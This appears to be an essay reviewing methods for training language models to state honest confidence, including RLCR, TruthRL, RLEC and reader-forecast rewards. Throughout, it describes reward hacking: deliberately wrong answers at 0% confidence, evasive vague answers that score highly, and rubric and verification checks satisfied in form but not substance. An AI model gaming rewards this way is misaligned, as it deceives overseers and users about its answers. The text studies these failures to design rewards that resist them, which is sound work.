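Kalai and colleagues show that guessing improves scores on most tests, but they don't show how much of models' guessing comes from those tests. They didn't train any models under a different scoring system. Developers who face similar incentives also evidently make different choices. GPT-5-mini declined most SimpleQA questions when accuracy dominated the leaderboards, and hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience now range from 4% to 59% among leading companies' models.

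Better incentives also don't prevent the loss of right answers that Yona and colleagues describe. In the case study, the consistency check lowered Grok 4's accuracy from 49% to 36%.

A test with three grades can't reward the qualified answers that Yona and colleagues recommend. Humanity's Last Exam reports a calibration error alongside accuracy, but Kalai and colleagues object that a model could invent every answer, state 0% confidence each time and have a perfect calibration error. The stated confidence would warn users, but Kalai and colleagues say that withholding these answers may be better because some people ignore warnings. Still, they call their three categories "deliberately simple" and would like tests to cover phrases such as "I would guess".

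They also concede that ordinary tests are more realistic in one respect, because users rarely state a confidence threshold. The homeowner won't say how much a wrong estimate would hurt her. An assistant that follows stated penalties perfectly might still misjudge how careful to be when answering her question about the kitchen, and an open-rubric test wouldn't reveal that.

Penalties for wrong answers also suit some tasks better than others. Artificial Analysis (2025) notes that an attempt that may fail can be useful in work such as coding. A programmer can run the code, see that it fails and ask for another version, so a wrong attempt may waste only a few minutes. But a wrong drug dose can do harm before anyone notices the mistake.

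## Training that rewards honest doubt but not vagueness

A developer can use a better scoring rule in the training reward as well as in the test. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the developer didn't anticipate, so it helps to check how each method would score an evasive answer. That score depends on the formula and on how strictly the grader judges correctness.

### One reward for accuracy and honest confidence

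Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable questions rewards a lucky guess as much as knowledge. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The part after the minus sign is the Brier score of a single answer.

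| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | −1 |
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the answer has a chance *p* of being right. The expected Brier score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), so the expected reward is

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is highest when it reports its confidence honestly (q = p), and that average is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer it thinks most likely. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct earns 0.36 on average, and one with a 30% chance earns 0.09.

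A penalty based on the gap between a model's confidence and its correctness needs to square that gap. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests using the gap without squaring it. A model that is 70% sure would then lose an average of 0.42 points by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, so the penalty would teach it to overstate its confidence.

### When a deliberate mistake pays

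A model rewarded only for calibration can get a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tried such a reward on a model they had already trained for accuracy. It soon produced empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. RLCR rewards correctness as well as calibration, so a wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0. An honest attempt that accurately states its probability p of being right earns p² on average, which is more than 0 whenever the model has any chance of being right.

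This protection depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. At stated confidence q, the penalty is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A model that honestly states 1% confidence and turns out to be right gains one point for the answer but loses 4.6 for the confidence. An honest answer at 30% has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, so the model does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence, which earns 0. Honest answers beat that only above about 65% confidence.

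Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. At any confidence level, the calibration penalty for a right answer may exceed the penalty for a wrong one by at most the value of being right. The difference is 1 − 2p with the Brier score, which never exceeds 1, but with the logarithmic score it grows without limit as p approaches zero.

They tested this with a guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. The model trained with the Brier version predicted correctly 34.4% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. The model trained with the logarithmic version gave an invalid answer at 0% confidence nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy was zero.

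On real questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse, and it reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% for the Brier version. One reason may be that the prompt for the guessing game offered the invalid answer as an option, whereas on real questions the model would have had to discover the trick by itself. The Brier version is still the safer choice because it can't be exploited this way.

### How well RLCR works

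Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have reason for doubt. The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other sets | ECE | AUROC |
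|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After ordinary training, the model's ECE on HotpotQA equaled its error rate, because it almost always stated close to 100% confidence. RLCR lowered accuracy there by about one point. Unlike Leng and colleagues' remedies for preference tuning, RLCR improved discrimination, so the model did more than lower its confidence on every answer.

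The RLCR model also writes a short analysis of its own uncertainty before giving a confidence score. The analysis helped, but the reward mattered more. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large. Damani and colleagues also found that when the model gave several incompatible answers to such a question, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%.

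*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the comparison with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on mathematics. RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by about two points for Qwen2.5-7B, less than one for Qwen3-8B and seven for a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. On other subjects, the expected calibration error remained between 0.20 and 0.28.

Their own method has the model give a second confidence score, for its reasoning, and adds two penalties. For right answers, it penalizes a gap between the two scores, and for wrong answers it penalizes high confidence in the reasoning. This cut the ECE on other subjects to between 0.16 and 0.19 and recovered some of the lost accuracy. But with the added penalties, a model no longer gets the highest expected reward by stating its true confidence. If both penalties have a weight of 1, a model with a 50% chance of being right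 does best by stating 40%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from understatement that offsets the model's overconfidence on unfamiliar subjects. Discrimination on those subjects improved for only one of the three models.

### A vague answer can earn almost full marks

RLCR rewards answers that are likely to be right, and vague answers are very likely to be right. If someone asks when a bridge opened, "in the twentieth century" might have a 99% chance of being true and "in 1958" a 50% chance. If the grader accepts any true answer, the expected reward is 0.99² = 0.98 for the century and 0.5² = 0.25 for the year, so training would teach the model to give only the century. Answering "It depends on many factors" with 100% confidence would get the full reward of 1.

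Damani and colleagues avoided this on HotpotQA by requiring an exact match with the reference answer. Such a grader would mark "in the twentieth century" wrong, so a model that gave that answer could do no better than state 0% confidence and receive no reward. But exact matching also rejects useful answers such as "between 1955 and 1960", and most questions people ask an assistant have no single correct wording.

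A developer could give more reward for a correct answer when it is more informative. As an untested illustration, the reward could be *w* × *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *w* is the weight for informativeness, *c* is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not, and *q* is the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the assistant honestly states that probability, the average reward is *wp* − *p*(1 − *p*).

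| Answer | Chance of being true | Unweighted reward | Weight | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In the twentieth century" | 99% | 0.98 | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| "In 1958", from a model that is 50% sure | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| "In 1958", from a model that is 40% sure | 40% | 0.16 | 1 | 0.16 |

A model now does best by naming the year if it is 50% sure of it, but by naming the century if it is only 40% sure. A developer would want this, since the coarse answer scores better only when the model's confidence in the year is too low to justify the finer one.

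But the formula fails for less certain coarse answers. With a weight of 0.2, an answer that is less than 80% likely to be true has a negative expected reward, so a model that is 75% sure of the century would get a higher expected reward by naming a random year with 1% confidence. We can fix this by multiplying the whole reward by the weight, instead of only the point for correctness. The expected reward for an honest answer is then w × p². This gives 0.20, 0.25 and 0.16 for the three answers in the table, and 0.11 for a century that is 75% likely.

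Somebody still has to choose the weights, which determine how much the model will guess. If the century has a weight of 0.05, naming the year scores better on average as soon as the model is 22% sure. At 0.2 the model must be more than 44% sure, and at 0.5 more than 70%. The right weight depends on what the listener needs, so no formula can settle it. A homeowner deciding when to book a holiday needs to know the month her kitchen will be finished, while one deciding whether to renovate at all may only need to know that it will take months rather than weeks.

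Human raters could set the weights, but people like narrow estimates, so this would probably make the model guess too much. A developer could also calculate the weights from the share of possibilities that an answer rules out. The weights would then at least not depend on style, so "between 1900 and 1999" would score no higher than "in the twentieth century". For numerical ranges, the Winkler score already penalizes wider ranges.

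*Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) trains models to give less specific answers when they are less confident, using agreement among a model's sampled answers to decide how specific each answer should be. This requires no weights, though a developer presumably still has to choose how much agreement is enough. It also can't catch a specific but wrong answer that the model gives every time.

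Models learn to exploit rewards for being true. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that a model trained on a factuality reward alone won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model, apparently because some of its facts were less relevant. Another version, which added correct but general statements that had less to do with the question, won only 36.9%. When the training also rewarded relevance, the model won 54.4%, and its share of true statements was still 23 points higher than the original model's.

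The same problem occurs in software verification. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal statements of what a program guarantees, which a checker then tries to prove. A statement that is true of every program always passes, so it can score higher than a serious attempt that fails. *SpecRL* gives such empty statements a score of zero. A formal checker can identify many of them, but a person or another model has to judge whether an answer about kitchens is informative.

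### Rewarding "I don't know"

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward that doesn't require the model to state its confidence. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −1, so answering is worthwhile when the model is more than 50% confident.

The middle value matters because they, like Damani and colleagues, used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score −1, a group that contains only these two reinforces neither. With three values, the model learns to prefer "I don't know" in that case, and learns to answer if the group also contains a right answer.

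Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and let it consult retrieved documents. Averaged over four sets of questions, the version trained with a two-valued reward got 52% right and 48% wrong, and almost never abstained. The version trained with a three-valued reward got 44% right and 19% wrong, which is 8 percentage points fewer right answers and 29 points fewer wrong ones.

They also tried rewarding or penalizing abstention itself. These are the results on CRAG, the set of questions they used for training:

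| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| 0 | 50% | 57% | 19% | 24% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 51% | 16% | 34% |

Wei and colleagues conclude that a positive reward for abstaining encourages excessive abstention and that a reward of zero is best. But they judged all three versions by the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, the same rule used to train the zero-reward version. If each abstention counted for half a point, the version trained that way would lead by 51.6 to 49.2. Under that rule, a model should answer only when it is at least 75% sure, so it should abstain more often. Whether that is too often depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

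If the grader counts "it depends on many factors" as an abstention, that answer earns 0 from this reward, the same as "I don't know". Training would then favor neither over the other, and a model that already tends to be vague could stay that way. A developer who wants the model to abstain openly has to set the grader to mark the vague answer as wrong, which loses a point, or at least to give it a lower reward than "I don't know".

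Rewarding abstention also doesn't teach a model degrees of doubt. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, then told it to answer every question and state its confidence. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA was 0.31, much closer to ordinary training's 0.37 than to RLCR's 0.03. During training, the better choice between answering and abstaining had depended only on whether its confidence was above or below 50%.

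### Letting the user set the threshold

A fixed penalty for errors suits only one kind of user. Kalai and colleagues proposed stating the penalty in the question, which suggests training a single model to follow whatever threshold the user sets. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried this by drawing a random threshold *t* for each training question, putting it in the prompt and deducting t/(1 − t) points for an error. The model's rates of refusal and error hardly changed with the threshold.

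*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to the training algorithm. GRPO usually takes the difference between each answer's reward and the group average and divides it by the group's standard deviation, which removes most of the information about the threshold. Some researchers had suspected instead that one small model can't learn so many policies at once.

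Suppose a group consists of four wrong answers and four abstentions, which score 0. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the average is −0.5 and the wrong answers are 0.5 below it. At 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so the average is −4.5 and the wrong answers are 4.5 below it. The standard deviations are also 0.5 and 4.5, so dividing by them gives the wrong answers −1 in both cases. The model therefore receives the same correction whether the user wanted 50% or 90% reliability. Only groups that contain all three of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions keep some of the difference, and such groups were rare.

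RLEC, the method from He and colleagues, leaves out the division. Without it, an error at a threshold of 99% loses 99 points and can outweigh everything else the model is learning. RLEC therefore gradually shrinks the rewards at high thresholds during training, until a right answer scores 1 − t and a wrong one scores −t. Because all the rewards at a given threshold shrink by the same factor, answering still raises the expected reward only when the chance of being right is above t.

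He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics and HotpotQA and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the requested accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the RLEC model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Changing the requested accuracy had little effect with the earlier method or TruthRL. When they put the division back into RLEC, its results also stopped changing with the requested accuracy, which is good evidence for their explanation.

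The model clearly follows the user's request, but 81% is well short of 90%. Results also varied widely around that average, depending on the subject. On school mathematics, the model met every target. On SimpleQA Verified, which asks about obscure facts, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 points on average, about as much as after ordinary training (39 points). Errors on such questions often come from missing knowledge, as He and colleagues note. The model declined more of these questions, but it couldn't separate right from wrong among the answers it still gave, so the new reward didn't remove the limit that Yona and colleagues describe.

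RLEC and RLCR are closely related. Suppose a program shows an RLCR model's answer only if the stated confidence reaches a threshold, and scores the result with RLEC's final reward. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 100% and doubled, that score equals RLCR's reward. RLCR therefore trains a model for every threshold at once and lets whoever reads the stated confidence decide whether it is high enough.

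In He and colleagues' comparison, RLEC missed its targets by less than RLCR at both model sizes. On a score that also counts lost answers, RLCR did better with 4 billion parameters and RLEC with 30 billion. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 10 points, so it couldn't distinguish a demand for 92% reliability from one for 98%. RLEC's drawback in ordinary conversation is that the homeowner would have to say how reliable an answer she wants, and would get no estimate when the model falls short of that.

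### Teaching a model to hedge in words

None of these rewards teaches a model when to say "probably". Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did so by having models imitate corrected versions of their own answers:

1. Sample ten answers to a question.
2. For each answer, find the share of the others that don't contradict it.
3. Add a hedge that people associate with that share, such as "likely" for 55 to 70% or "very likely" for 80 to 90%.
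4. Train the model on the hedged answers.

The study used 5,654 questions from PopQA. Training raised OLMo2 13B's faithfulness score, which measures how well the certainty it expresses matches the consistency of its answers, from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty had raised the score only to 0.58. The gain carried over to two other sets of questions, but accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 points. A model that hedged every answer equally could score about 0.75, so 0.78 is less impressive than it looks. The trained model does vary its hedges, though. It called Woody Allen "very likely" the director of *Anything Else*, but said its answer about another film was "unlikely" to be right.

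Imitation training doesn't score the model's answers, so it doesn't reward vaguer ones. But the method also doesn't make an already vague model more specific. "Renovation times depend on many factors" contradicts none of the other answers, so step 3 would add "it is certain that" to it.

### Several answers instead of a vague one

When a model is unsure which of a few answers is right, it can list them. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to reward such lists. The model gives a fixed number of different answers, each with a probability. It earns a point for each right answer and loses the average squared error of its probabilities.

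One test used DDXPlus, a set of invented patients for whom several diagnoses may be reasonable. The model named three illnesses for each patient, such as tuberculosis at 40% and pneumonia and bronchitis at 30% each. On average, 0.77 of the three diagnoses were correct, compared with 0.65 when a model trained with ordinary RLCR answered three separate times. The list also took less than half as much text as the three separate answers.

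But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give one answer. There was no such loss on HotpotQA. A doctor deciding what to test for may prefer the list, but a user who reads only the first line would be worse off.

Lists leave less room for evasion than coarse answers do. The developer fixes the number of answers, so the model can't list everything. When only one answer can be right, the probabilities must total no more than 100%. But a lenient grader would still accept "an infection" as one of three diagnoses, so each item has to be as precise as a single answer would have to be.

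### Scoring the reader's forecast

Another method rewards a model according to how its answer affects a reader. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had a model write a paragraph on a topic. A simulated reader then used the paragraph to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave the right answer.

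Vagueness lowers the model's reward here. Suppose the question is what year the bridge opened. If the paragraph says only "in the twentieth century", the reader gives each of the 100 years a probability of 1%, and the reward is ln(0.01) = −4.6. If it says "1958, about 50% sure, otherwise some other year in that century", the reader gives 1958 half the probability and divides the rest among the other 99 years. If that is the model's true confidence, the expected reward is about −3.0. A paragraph that states a wrong year as certain gets the lowest reward.

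A logarithmic reward can encourage deliberate mistakes in RLCR because the model chooses the claim whose truth the reward depends on, so it can pick one that is certain to be false. Band and colleagues' method avoids this problem because the model can't choose the question, and misleading the reader only lowers the probability of the right answer.

This method also replaces the informativeness weights with something more natural, the questions readers are asked. The vague paragraph does as well as the precise one if readers are asked only for the century, but it does badly if they need the year. The developer still has to choose the questions, but can base them on what users do with an answer, such as deciding whether to rent a kitchen until November.

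Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B, now a very old model, on trivia questions. They first taught it to summarize many of its own paragraphs with matching expressions of confidence, and then applied the reward. People who read its paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than those who read paragraphs from a model trained only for factual accuracy, and their forecasts were at least about as accurate. Simulated readers showed the same result. However, the instructions told readers to ignore what they already knew. A reader outside the study might correct the model's mistakes or misread its hedges.

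The reward didn't eliminate vagueness. When the trained model wrote biographies, a task it hadn't practiced, a larger share of its claims were true, but Band and colleagues attribute this partly to the claims being less precise. In one example, the model was "certain" that the engineer Rory Byrne had had a profound impact on Formula 1 cars, but only 75% confident about which teams he had worked for. The reward depends only on what the reader needs to answer the question, so the rest of the model's paragraph can be vague without lowering the reward.

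### Questions without an answer key

RLCR, TruthRL, RLEC, the training on lists and the reader's forecast all require the right answer during training. In the kitchen example, the answer is eventually known, so a developer could collect records of finished renovations, hide the completion dates and train a model to predict them. The result would depend on whether those kitchens resemble the ones users ask about, and collecting records for every subject would be slow and expensive.

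Many questions never get an answer key, such as whether a friend should change careers or whether a government should regulate social media. Eikema and colleagues' method can still run on these questions because it compares the model only with itself. But it makes hedges match how consistent the model's answers are, and nobody can check whether the consistent answers are good.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* suggests using self-consistency, or agreement among several models, when there is no answer key. Rewarding either one would encourage evasion. A model can answer "it depends on many factors" every time, and other models will agree with it, so the emptiest answer would look the best supported.

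For open questions, developers often use a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain, and a language model checks each item. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training this way can fail even when the grader applies the rubric correctly. After training, a model's answers scored higher than the original model's on the rubric, but similar judges preferred the original model's answers when they compared the two without it. The trained model had learned to satisfy the listed items at the expense of qualities the rubric left out, such as factual precision and relevance.

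An item such as "acknowledges uncertainty" would be especially easy to satisfy, because "I may be mistaken" meets it on every question. A developer could instead ask for the fact that would change the answer, such as whether the permit has arrived. That is harder to satisfy with a stock phrase, but a model can invent a plausible fact, and without an answer key the grader can only judge for itself whether the fact matters.
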